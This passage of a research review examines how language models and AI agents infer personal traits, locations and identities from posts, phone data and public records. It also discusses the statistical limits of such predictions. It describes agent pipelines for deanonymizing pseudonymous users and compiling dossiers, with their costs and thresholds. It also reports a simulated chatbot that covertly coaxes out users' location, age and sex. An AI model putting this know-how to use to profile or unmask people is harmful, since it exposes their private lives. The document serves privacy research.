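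The true share may be somewhat lower, since a keyword search misses requests phrased in other words and possibly those in other languages. Most participants also lived in Europe. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 95%, for 7,051 memory updates. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told users in its help pages that they controlled what ChatGPT remembers, but also that it might save useful details without being asked.

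OpenAI also said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues found that 7% of entries contained special category data, such as health and religion, which European law protects more strictly. About 35% of participants had an entry about their health. These figures are approximate because another language model classified the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

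Most entries repeated or summarised what a user had said. A language model compared the entries with the user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. The history included earlier memory entries, so an entry could count as well supported because it repeated an older one. Even so, the study shows that the system mostly stores what people tell it, which is a different privacy problem from inferring what they have not disclosed.

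### What an app could infer from a phone

Social media apps often ask for access to a phone's photos, contacts, calendar and location. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) tested what a language model could do with that access. The Harvard-led team built an app and recruited 465 Americans, who installed it and let it upload their calendar entries, contacts, current location and ten photos. The app favoured screenshots and photos from folders with names like "private" or "secret". Openly available language models then drafted inferences about each person and selected the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right.

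| Participant's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Some of the correct inferences were intimate. The system told one participant that they had ADHD and took Concerta for it. Others were easy to get right because they could be true of anyone in the user's family, such as a statement that the user "or someone close to them" had some problem.

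Wrong assumptions about income made up a third of the errors. The models tended to assume that people who lived in wealthy neighbourhoods were wealthy themselves. This mistake was probably more common than it would be among Americans in general, because 29% of the participants earned less than $25,000 a year. Other inferences were out of date or applied to the wrong person. The system inferred from one participant's photos that they had a personal connection to a horse, but the person standing next to the horse was the participant's daughter.

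Radway and colleagues consider their accuracy figures a lower bound, because a large company would have more data and computing power. Such a company could plausibly find more facts, but it is less plausible that it would get a larger share of them right, because the prototype showed people only its five best guesses. They also compare their results with those of data brokers, which on average assign people to the right gender and age bracket 24.4% of the time. But a broker has to answer the same question about everyone, while the prototype could choose which claims to make.

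Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One person whose income the system had overestimated worried about how the tax authorities or a burglar might act on the mistake. Pew had found the same pattern on Facebook, where 78% of users who thought their list was inaccurate were uncomfortable with it, compared with 48% of those who thought it was accurate.

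## Language models that profile people from public posts

Most of the predictions described so far needed a training set, and a model fitted to predict age could predict nothing else. A large language model (LLM) can predict many attributes without a separate training set for each. Anyone who can paste a person's posts into a chat window can ask where the writer lives, how old they are or whether they are married, and get an answer within seconds.

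### Why "hook turn" points to Melbourne

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about an intersection on their commute and writes, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, identified the city as Melbourne, although the comment names no place and the account shows no real name. In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the left-hand side of the road, and Melbourne is famous for the manoeuvre, which keeps waiting cars off the tram tracks. The researchers invented all the examples in the paper, including this one, but modelled them closely on real ones.

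A method based on word counts would probably have missed the clue "hook turn". Schwartz and colleagues dropped every phrase that fewer than 1% of their volunteers had used, and very few people ever write this one. Even without that rule, their method would have needed many Melburnians in the training set who had used the phrase. GPT-4 had learned the link between hook turns and Melbourne from its general training text, so it could infer the city from one mention.

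Other clues take a few steps of reasoning. In one sample comment, a writer from Switzerland mentions having to do "RS" before university. RS is recruit school, basic military training that is compulsory for Swiss men but not women, so the writer is probably a man. In another, the writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing while in first grade, which would make them about 60 in 2023.

Two smaller experiments in the same paper tested whether working without a training set reduces accuracy. In one, GPT-4 guessed the gender of Twitter users from 100 tweets each and was right 90.2% of the time. The best entry in a 2018 competition on the same kind of data, a model trained on 3,000 labelled users, had scored 82.2%, though the two test sets were not identical. Half of the users were women, so random guessing would have scored 50%. In the other experiment, GPT-4 received a few facts about people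 in US census data and predicted a missing one. For income, gender and place of birth, it was nearly as accurate as a standard model fitted to about 100,000 census records. This suggests that GPT-4 has learned rough population statistics as well as local trivia.

### GPT-4 and 520 Reddit profiles

The main experiment used Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of topic forums called subreddits, where most people write under pseudonyms. Staab and colleagues took 520 profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read every profile themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, how certain they were, and how hard the inference was. They then gave the comments to GPT-4 and eight other models and told them to reason through the text and make three ranked guesses for each attribute.

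GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the 1,066 answers that the researchers were at least "quite certain" about, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2% of them.

| Attribute | Answers | First guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Current location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
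| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

A guess of a specific age counted as right if it was within five years. For income, the model chose among five bands, so random guessing would have been right about 20% of the time. Larger models did better, with accuracy rising from 51% for the smallest of Meta's three Llama 2 models to 66% for the largest. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one could probably infer more from the same comments.

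### Whose answers counted as correct

The researchers labelled the 520 Reddit users' attributes by reading their comments, and didn't check the labels with the users themselves. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4's inferences matched those of a careful human reader. If a user had lied about their age, and both the reader and GPT-4 inferred the false age, GPT-4's answer was counted as correct.

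Human readers tend to agree with each other. The researchers labelled about a quarter of the data twice, and where both readers were fairly certain, they gave the same answer for 222 of 246 attributes. GPT-4's first guess was right for 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent errors may have been cases where people would also disagree.

The 85% figure also leaves out everything the readers couldn't work out. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the test included only 1,066 of them (26%), or about two per person. GPT-4 may have been no better than the readers at inferring the other 74%, so the figure doesn't show that a model can determine 85% of the personal facts about a typical Reddit user.

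Even two facts per person is probably more than most users reveal, because the researchers chose comments from 381 subreddits they expected to be revealing. Many are for a single city or state, and others cover subjects such as breastfeeding or wedding planning. Of the 1,184 answers that the readers originally recorded, 311 were in the easiest of five grades of difficulty, where the writer more or less states the fact, for example by writing that he is an entrepreneur. A program that reports such a fact has inferred very little. Only 23 answers were in the hardest grade.

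The test put GPT-4 at a disadvantage because the readers could see which subreddit each comment came from and the model could not. The readers had relied on the subreddit's name for 51 answers, and GPT-4 got many of these right from the text alone.

The study is therefore strong evidence that a program can infer what an attentive stranger could from someone's comments, but weaker evidence about how much an average person's comments reveal.

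Two people spent a total of 112 hours over a week labelling the profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour, or roughly $4.30 per profile. GPT-4 took less than half an hour and cost about $20, or roughly 4 cents per profile. Tools that strip names and places from text reduced GPT-4's accuracy but left much of it intact. The models rarely refused to answer.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that seems friendly but steers the conversation to find out a user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, whom the researchers had instructed not to reveal these facts. Across 224 conversations based on 20 invented people, the chatbot's first guess was right 59% of the time overall, 60% for location and 68% for sex. The result for sex is unimpressive because random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but 60% is far above chance for naming the right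 city. It is unknown whether real people would reveal as much as GPT-4 did when it played them.

### Clues spread over posts and photographs

The Reddit test used only text, and a single comment was often enough to infer a personal attribute. On picture-based platforms such as Instagram, a photograph of a user's favourite snack shop, a metro station they pass every evening and the outline of a map in a screenshot of a delayed delivery could together narrow down where they live, even if no single post reveals it.

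*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SopriBench, a test of this kind of cumulative inference. The researchers studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote to learn how people reveal personal facts, then used a language model to create 50 fictional users with 500 posts and 1,569 images. The model planned which facts each user would leak and spread the clues across ordinary-looking posts. Of the 781 leaked facts, 8% are stated openly, 29% are implicit and 63% can be inferred only by combining several posts.

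The score takes account of how precise and how sensitive each inference is:

score = Σgⱼsⱼ / Σsⱼ

Here gⱼ runs from 0 for a wrong answer about fact j to 1 for a fully specific one, and sⱼ is the fact's sensitivity, from 1 to 5. As an invented example, suppose a user leaks their home address (sensitivity 5) and their diet (sensitivity 1). A program that gets the diet exactly right (g = 1) but finds only the city (g = 0.4) scores (0.4 × 5 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 0.5. An ordinary accuracy measure would give it 100%, even though knowing someone's city is much less dangerous than knowing their exact address.

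The strongest existing method that Peng and colleagues tried, a single AI agent, scored 0.44. Their own system, Argus, scored 0.55, and its biggest gain was on facts that required several posts. Argus forms a hypothesis, such as that the user works in a certain district, then looks for other posts or public information that would confirm or contradict it. It also records which posts support each conclusion. When the researchers removed the checking step, Argus got more facts at least roughly right, but its score fell.

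GraphProfiler, another system from 2026, also traces each inference to the posts behind it. This helps people decide which of their posts to delete, but it is equally useful to a stranger checking whether an inference is sound.

SopriBench has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the Reddit data. Its correct answers are certain because a program invented them, but a program also invented the clues. A language model may find hints planted by another language model easier to spot than the ones people leave by accident. The 63% also reflects how the test was designed and doesn't measure how often real users leak facts this way. The pictures were realistic enough, however, that people did no better than chance at telling them from real ones.

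*Social-HUMINT* (2026) used a language model to measure what the Facebook and LinkedIn pages of 14 volunteers, all cybersecurity professionals from one professional network, exposed about them. The model did significantly better than chance, though its accuracy dropped for the people with the most material, whose profiles nearly filled what it could read at once. The sample is too small to support an estimate for anyone else.

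Finding a location from a photograph no longer takes a specialised system either. In April 2025 the technology site TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT users were uploading photographs to OpenAI's new o3 model and asking it where each one was taken, sometimes down to the restaurant. A street scene or a menu can reveal a location much as the hook turn does, because the model needs to recognise only one detail that is common in one place and rare elsewhere.

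### Why personality is harder than location

Language models have been much less accurate at inferring personality. In 2024 Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Facebook users' status updates and asked the models to estimate each user's Big Five scores. On average, the estimates correlated at 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire results. This is slightly below the 0.31 to 0.42 that Schwartz and colleagues got a decade earlier by counting words and phrases, but the language models did not need the labelled data from tens of thousands of volunteers that the older method required.

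More revealing text does not seem to solve the problem. In 2025, Jianfeng Zhu and colleagues tested three newer models on interviews with 555 people who had also taken a ten-question personality test. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.27. The models gave consistent answers when asked again, so random variation in their output does not explain the weak results.

Part of the reason may be that a single sentence can establish where someone lives but not how conscientious they are. Personality shows up as a slight tendency across many situations, and a person's posts cover only some of them. Noise in short questionnaires also lowers the correlations, as it did in the study of Likes.

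The difference also comes partly from how the researchers scored the tests. The Reddit study counted only facts that a human reader could find in the comments, whereas a personality questionnaire gives everyone a score, whether or not their posts show any sign of the traits it measures. If Staab and colleagues had asked all 520 users for their income and scored GPT-4 on every answer, its accuracy would probably have been well below 62.5%. Language models probably do infer facts more accurately than personality, but comparing 85% accuracy with a correlation of 0.29 exaggerates the gap.

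### From a pseudonym to a name

A profile of a pseudonymous account is more dangerous if someone can link it to a real person. Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to uniquely identify 87% of Americans. A model that infers a writer's city, age and occupation provides some of the details needed to identify them, and an agent (a language model that can search the web and choose what to look up next) can try to find the rest.

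Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an LLM agent could identify users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. So that they could check its answers, they chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn page, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the material. The agent received a summary of what each person had revealed in their posts and searched the web for a match. It could decline to answer.

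Of the 338 targets, the agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name almost all of the rest. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was 90% (226 of 251). Its recall, the share of all targets that it named correctly, was 67% (226 of 338). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52% and precision between 72% and 90%.

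People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they have probably left more clues in their posts than people who are trying to. Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The studies of Likes and faces had the same sampling problem.

Lermen and colleagues argue that this bias inflates recall but should not make wrong guesses more common. Even if they are right, precision would be lower for a more careful group. If the agent correctly named only 20% of 338 such people, or 68, and made the same 25 mistakes, its precision would drop from 90% to 73%.

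Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on people who really were anonymous, using interviews that the AI company Anthropic had conducted with scientists about their use of AI. Anthropic had removed identifying details from 125 interviews and published them. The researchers ran the agent on the 33 in which the scientists discussed their past research. It proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be correct. The paper and CyberScoop, a security news site, both report a figure of 9 out of 125, but that total includes 92 scientists whom the agent never tried to identify.

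*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the exercise to all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, including those with creative professionals and other workers. It found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. Scientists may be easier to find because they publish papers about the work they describe in interviews. Neither team could confirm its matches against a list of true names, so both figures are estimates.

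### Searching for one person among thousands

Lermen and colleagues also tried the reverse task, finding the pseudonymous account of someone whose name is known, as a stalker or an employer might want to do. They looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One language model summarised each account, a fast search picked the 100 most similar accounts for each LinkedIn profile, and more capable models compared those candidates closely and gave confidence ratings.

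If the attacker acts only on the most confident matches, so that 99% are correct, the method finds 45.1% of the people. An older technique that compares lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, finds 0.1%. The fast search alone finds 4.4%, so most of the improvement comes from using a model to assess the evidence for each candidate.

The method is much weaker when people reveal little about themselves. In another test, the researchers split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a large film forum and several smaller ones, then tried to match the two halves using only the films people discussed. At 99% precision, they matched 2.8% of the users. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who mentioned at least ten. Someone who writes a lot under one pseudonym is therefore at much greater risk than someone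 who posts occasionally.

In all these tests, the person was always somewhere in the pool. In practice, the stalker's target may have no account on the site at all, and any match is then wrong. Precision therefore depends on how many targets have an account to find:

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have an account in the pool, R is the recall, M is how often the method picks the wrong account for someone who has one, and F is how often it picks any account for someone who has none. As a hypothetical example, suppose R is 45% and both M and F are 0.5%. If every target has an account in the pool, precision is 99%. If only one target in 100 has one, the same method's precision drops to 47%.

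An attacker can compensate by requiring more confidence before accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues estimate that when only one target in 10,000 has a match, their method could still find 9% of the people who have one, at 90% precision. This estimate is fragile because it requires the false-match rate, F, to be about one in a million, and they tested only about 5,000 people who had no match. Even if the method made no mistakes on those 5,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,700, in which case fewer than 2% of its matches would be correct. The results for people known to be in the pool are much better supported.

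### Dossiers on volunteers

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes a person's name and writes a dossier on them from sources that anyone can query online. They tested it on consenting volunteers, who could check the results, so the study includes feedback from the people profiled, which the Reddit study lacked.

Some of the volunteers were startled. In one dossier, the agent compared the dates of two relationships and suggested that the relationships had overlapped. The volunteer confirmed it and wrote that this "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". Another dossier contained a home address the agent had worked out from an abbreviation in a family's email domain. A third connected a woman to her father, although neither had ever mentioned the other publicly. A fourth described how a volunteer's father had disappeared,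 which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

These inferences differ from a personality score. A model that predicts extraversion from Likes applies a pattern found in many people to a new person. The agent instead collects evidence about one particular person, and its conclusion about the overlapping relationships did not depend on how common affairs are. The individual facts were already available somewhere, but nobody had combined them.

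Antipov (2026) describes the study in more detail in a Russian-language news report, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. The researchers produced about 140 dossiers, and 89 volunteers read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and about 80% found at least one fact they thought would have been extremely hard to discover. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable.

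Besides posts, the agent used public registers, commercial databases and services that search data from past leaks, according to Antipov. It could therefore compile a long dossier on someone who has posted very little. However, people who volunteer for a study like this may well have a larger online presence than most.

The volunteers' estimate of 30 hours is only an opinion, so Paleka and colleagues also hired professionals. Three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, and the agent answered the same 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven volunteers. Antipov reports these results:

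| | Average cost per person investigated | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Private investigators | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | about 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The paper's claim that agents match professionals at one-eighteenth of the cost comes from the first two rows. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had. But the investigators spent only about four hours on each person, and they could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they might in an ordinary case. Seven people is also a small sample. The comparison shows only that an agent can cheaply do the online part of an investigator's job.

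Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. Even a low error rate can affect most dossiers because each contains so many statements. At a 3% error rate, a dossier with 300 statements would have nine false ones. In one case the agent mistook a pet cat's Facebook page for the profile of the volunteer's sister. In another it cast doubt on a volunteer's professional achievements without good reason.

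### When obscurity was the protection

Staab and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues both argue that language models threaten privacy mainly because they cost much less than a skilled human, rather than because they outperform one. Most people have had privacy online because nobody had enough reason to spend days collecting their information, not because it was secret. American lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. The European Union's highest court relied on a similar idea in 2014, when it ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts from its search results, even though the notice itself was public.

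The effect of a lower price can be put as a simple condition. An investigation is worth paying for when

p × v > c

where p is the chance that it turns up something useful, v is what the finding is worth to the investigator and c is the cost. Suppose a blackmailer thinks that one person in ten has a secret worth $500. The expected gain is $50 per person, so paying an investigator $284 each time would lose money, while paying $16 for an agent would make a profit. The secrets are the same and so is the blackmailer, but now it pays to investigate everyone.

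The change is therefore largest for people whom nobody would have singled out. Celebrities and prominent dissidents already had to assume that someone would spend $284 to investigate them, but an ordinary person who signed a petition did not. Investigating 1,000 signatories would cost $284,000 at the investigators' price and $16,000 at the agent's, which a small organisation could afford. At the roughly 4 cents per profile that Staab and colleagues paid, a list of likely ages, cities and occupations for a million Reddit accounts would cost about $38,000, compared with more than $4 million for human readers.

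For a person with one determined pursuer, such as a former partner, the price matters less, because the pursuer might have been willing to spend 30 hours on the search anyway. But the search now takes less skill, because a pursuer who would not have known where to look can leave that to the agent.

The cost of checking the results has not fallen as fast. Reading a 12,800-word dossier takes about an hour, and verifying it takes much longer. An investigator who needs to be right has to pay for that time, so the saving is smaller than 18-fold. A scammer who sends thousands of messages can skip the checking because they lose almost nothing by guessing wrong. An employer with a hundred applicants can skip it too, but a mistake then harms the applicant, who may never learn that the dossier existed.

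## What a prediction says about one person

An employer screening an applicant needs to know how likely a prediction is to be right about that applicant. The usual scores, the AUC and the correlation, do not give this probability directly. It has to be calculated from one of them and, for an attribute that people either have or lack, from the base rate as well.

### From an AUC to a list of names

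The share of people flagged by a model who really have the attribute is its positive predictive value (PPV). If b is the base rate, t is the share of the group that the model flags, and f is the share of everyone else that it flags, then

PPV = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The AUC of 0.88 for distinguishing gay from straight men in the study of Likes is a good worked example because 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. The numbers below were calculated for this report and do not come from the study. They are based on the assumption that both groups' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread. An AUC of 0.88 then means the average gay man scores 1.66 standard deviations above the average straight man.

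In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 43 are gay and 957 are straight. A cut-off that finds 80% of the gay men is 0.84 standard deviations below their average score and 0.82 above the straight men's average. About 20.6% of the straight men score above it. A stricter cut-off, which only 1% of the straight men exceed, is 2.33 standard deviations above the straight men's average, and about a quarter of the gay men exceed it.

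| Cut-off | Gay men flagged | Straight men flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of gay men | 34 | 197 | 15% |
| Flags 1% of straight men | 11 | 10 | 53% |

With the first cut-off, the probability that a man is gay rises from 4.3% to 15% if he is flagged and falls to about 1% if he is not. A flagged man is still far more likely to be straight. With the second cut-off, about half of the flagged men are gay, but three quarters of the gay men are not flagged.

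The assumption about normal curves seems reasonable, at least for a similar case. Kosinski and Wang's best result for men's faces had an AUC of 0.91, with 70 gay men in 1,000. The assumption implies that 44 of the 100 highest scorers would be gay, and about nine of the top ten. Kosinski and Wang reported 47 and nine.

The same model also has a different PPV in a group with a different base rate. The first cut-off would have a PPV of 80% if half of the 1,000 men were gay, and 4% if 1% were. This matters for reading published results because researchers often study samples in which the attribute is unusually common. In De Choudhury and colleagues' Twitter study, 36% of the sample belonged to the depressed group, and the model's PPV was 74%. If one person in six were depressed, its PPV would be about 50%.

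### From a correlation to one person's score

For a trait such as extraversion, a simple question is whether the model puts someone on the correct side of the median. If predicted and measured scores both follow normal curves, the share of people it gets right is

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A useless model gets 50%. The prediction also narrows the range in which a person's measured score is likely to fall, by a factor of √(1 − r²).

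| Correlation | Correct side of the median | Reduction in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.43 | 64% | 10% |
| 0.56 | 69% | 17% |

With a correlation of 0.43 for openness, the best personality result in the 2013 study of Likes, a model that guesses whether someone is above or below the median is wrong about more than one person in three. The model does better on people with extreme predictions. Someone it ranks exactly at the 90th percentile has a 73% chance of being above the median if r is 0.43, and 66% if r is 0.30.

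In *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021) got the same conversions by simulating 10 million people for each value of r. They needed a common scale because the 220 papers they reviewed used many different measures. Only 44 of the papers clearly reported separate data for fitting, tuning and testing the model. Among those that also reported usable figures, the highest credible correlations between predictions and people's own questionnaire scores were between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait.

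Two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9, so a prediction from digital data is a much poorer substitute for a questionnaire than another questionnaire is. The prediction may also measure something slightly different. In two studies where Novikov and colleagues could make the comparison, the predicted traits correlated more closely with each other than the self-reported traits did. A high predicted score for extraversion may therefore partly reflect other traits, and the reviewers warn against assuming that it is associated with being sociable, as a high questionnaire score would be.

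### Computers against friends

The best-known claim about accuracy for individuals is that computers judge people's personalities more accurately than their friends do. It comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), which used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-question personality test. Predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends.

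Hinds and Joinson (2024), in *Digital data and personality*, seem to have found that human judges predict personality more accurately than computers do. They pooled 534 results from 42 studies of computer predictions and got an average correlation of 0.30. For human judges, they combined 30 samples with 24,124 people and got correlations ranging from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness.

The two papers report similar accuracy for human judges, since 0.49 lies well inside the range that Hinds and Joinson found. They differ on the accuracy of computers, probably in large part because of the amount of data per person. According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse, and the average Facebook user had about 227. But the median volunteer in the 2013 study had only 68, so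 by these thresholds a friend would have judged about half of the volunteers at least as well as the model.

The pooled studies also vary widely in size and method. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) lists Facebook studies ranging from 62 participants to more than 50,000. A model fitted to a few dozen people has little chance of predicting as accurately as one fitted to tens of thousands. Hinds and Joinson's pool included videos and smartphone data as well as several social networks.

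Novikov and colleagues note that people who know someone well agree with that person's self-rating much more than strangers do, so whether a computer outperforms human judges can depend on who the judges are. The questionnaire also affects the comparison. The volunteers answered 100 questions about themselves, but their friends answered only ten about them, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A short form is noisier, which lowers the friends' correlation. If its reliability were 0.77 (an assumed figure), correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.49 to 0.56 and erase the computer's lead.

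One of the paper's reviewers discussed it in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, a blog post from Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests. The post gives accuracies of 74.5% for the friends and 78% for the computer. Those percentages are too high for bell-shaped scores, because they match a rule, (1 + r)/2, that suits attributes with only two values. The formula above gives 66% and 69%. By either method, the computer is right about roughly three more people in a hundred than the friends are.

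The reviewer notes that the friends' and the computer's judgments overlapped little. Friends' ratings still correlated with self-ratings at 0.42 after controlling for the computer's predictions, and the computer's predictions correlated with self-ratings at 0.38 after controlling for friends' ratings, so the two apparently reflect different information about a person. The reviewer adds that both Likes and questionnaire answers come from the person being judged. The model therefore links what people say they enjoy with what they say they are like, and may reveal less about how others see them.

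Youyou and colleagues found that a computer's personality predictions from Likes were better than friends' ratings at predicting outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. For some outcomes, they also beat the volunteers' own personality scores. This is good evidence that Likes contain useful information about people's lives. It is less clear that the information is about personality, since liking a politician's page, for instance, may reveal someone's politics directly.

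Reviews that cover only social media found correlations fairly close to the pooled 0.30. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, with better results when studies combined several types of data. Marengo and Montag found 0.34 for Facebook alone. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because 17 of the 23 studies in Marengo and Montag's review used data from myPersonality, so much of this literature describes the volunteers of a single app. Current language models, which need no such training data, perform in the same range. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, report average correlations of 0.32 to 0.35 between leading models' scores and self-reports, and 0.39 for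 a model they trained for the purpose.

### Other platforms, other languages and later years

Most of these figures come from testing a model on the same kind of data it learned from. Someone who buys or downloads a model will often use it on another kind, such as tweets instead of Facebook posts.

Accuracy usually falls when a model is applied to a different kind of data from the kind it was trained on, though the size of the drop varies widely. In one personality experiment that Novikov and colleagues describe, researchers trained models on Facebook posts and on transcribed speech, then tested each model on the other kind of data. Accuracy dropped from 67% to 60% on one dataset and from 61% to 53% on the other. *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety* (2019) reports a steeper fall. One model's predictions correlated with depression scores at 0.32 on Facebook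 but only 0.12 on Twitter, where the model would put a person on the correct side of the median 54% of the time. For anxiety, the correlation on Twitter was 0.20.

A model's accuracy can depend as much on the platform it is applied to as on whether it was trained on a different one. *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022) compared Facebook posts with text messages. Predictions from a model trained on Facebook posts had a correlation with depression of 0.25 on Facebook and 0.15 on text messages. The model trained on text messages did better on Facebook (0.32) than on text messages (0.09), which suggests that the Facebook posts were more revealing.

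Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, report the largest drop. They trained four language models on 35,556 posts to classify each post as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. On new posts from the same collection, the AUC was about 0.98. It fell to about 0.64 on a Reddit collection for the two models not previously trained on it, and to about 0.60 on Twitter for all four.

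Part of this drop comes from the test itself. The Reddit and Twitter posts were labelled by emotion, and Pall and Yadav converted those labels into conditions, counting a sad comment as depression and an angry one as stress. A model that correctly classed a sad remark about a football match as normal would have been marked wrong. The Reddit comments were also short, averaging 14 words compared with 118 in the original collection.

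The calibration results matter more for decisions about individuals. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the posts to which it gives a 70% probability belong to the category. The stated probabilities were off by about 6 percentage points on average on the original collection, and by 50 or more on Twitter. An employer or doctor who sees only the probability cannot detect this error.

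Labelled posts from the new platform can partly fix both problems. Pall and Yadav used 625 from Reddit and 286 from Twitter. Rescaling the models' probabilities with these posts removed 88% of the calibration error but left the ranking as poor as before. Training the models further on the same posts raised the AUC by 0.22 on average, although some of that gain may come from learning how the new posts were labelled. A platform can get labelled posts easily, but a buyer who applies a finished model to strangers may have none.

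People may also present themselves differently on different platforms. *VIKI* (2025) used Google's Gemini model to infer the personalities of people with accounts on several platforms. For the overwhelming majority, at least one trait differed by at least one point between platforms, and neuroticism differed most between LinkedIn and X. Without questionnaire scores for these people, real differences in self-presentation are hard to separate from Gemini's errors, and with five traits to compare, some differences would appear by chance anyway. Still, two employers who looked at different accounts could reach different conclusions about the same person.

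There is less evidence on other languages. Novikov and colleagues found one relevant experiment among the 220 papers they reviewed, in which a model that worked across two languages did better than a single-language model on three of the five traits. They list its data as speech clips rated by strangers, so the experiment shows little about whether a model trained on English posts could predict how, say, Polish users would describe themselves.

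Language models lose more accuracy on newer posts in some tasks than in others. *TimeLMs* (2022) found that a model trained on tweets up to early 2020 was up to 13.7% worse at predicting missing words (not traits) in tweets from late 2021. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, found that models became worse at recognising names and hate speech in later tweets, but not significantly worse at judging topic or sentiment. This may be because names and insults change faster than words for feelings. If so, a predictor of age that relies on slang might go out of date sooner than a predictor of neuroticism that relies on emotional words. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports that researchers have measured some decay in models that predict age and gender, but Novikov and colleagues found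 very few tests of whether one person's predicted personality is stable over time.

### Acting on millions and deciding about one

A model that is unreliable about most people can still be useful to someone who can choose whom to act on. Suppose an advertiser wants to reach extraverts and has predictions for a million users that have a correlation of only 0.30 with their actual scores. If it shows its advertisement to the 100,000 users with the highest predicted scores, about 71,000 of them will be above the median for extraversion, compared with 50,000 in a random selection. The advertiser benefits without needing to know which of the other 29,000 were mistakes.

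For a rare attribute, a large population also lets the model's user set a much stricter cut-off. With the AUC of 0.88 and the same assumptions as before, a cut-off with a PPV of 90% would find only about 2% of gay men. Among 1,000 men, the list would contain about one name on average. Among a million, it would contain about 920 names, about 830 of them correct. These figures depend on the extreme ends of the two curves, where the assumption of normality is least reliable, but they show why a government with access to a whole country's data could find a mediocre model useful even if the model missed 98% of the people the government was looking for.

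How accurate a prediction has to be depends on what a mistake costs. Acting on it pays if

PPV > c / (g + c)

where g is the gain from being right and c is the loss from being wrong. An advertiser that gains 50 cents from a suitable viewer and loses 1 cent on an unsuitable one needs a PPV of only 2%. Someone who considers a false accusation nine times as bad as a correct one is good needs 90%, which the model for gay men reaches only for a tiny minority.

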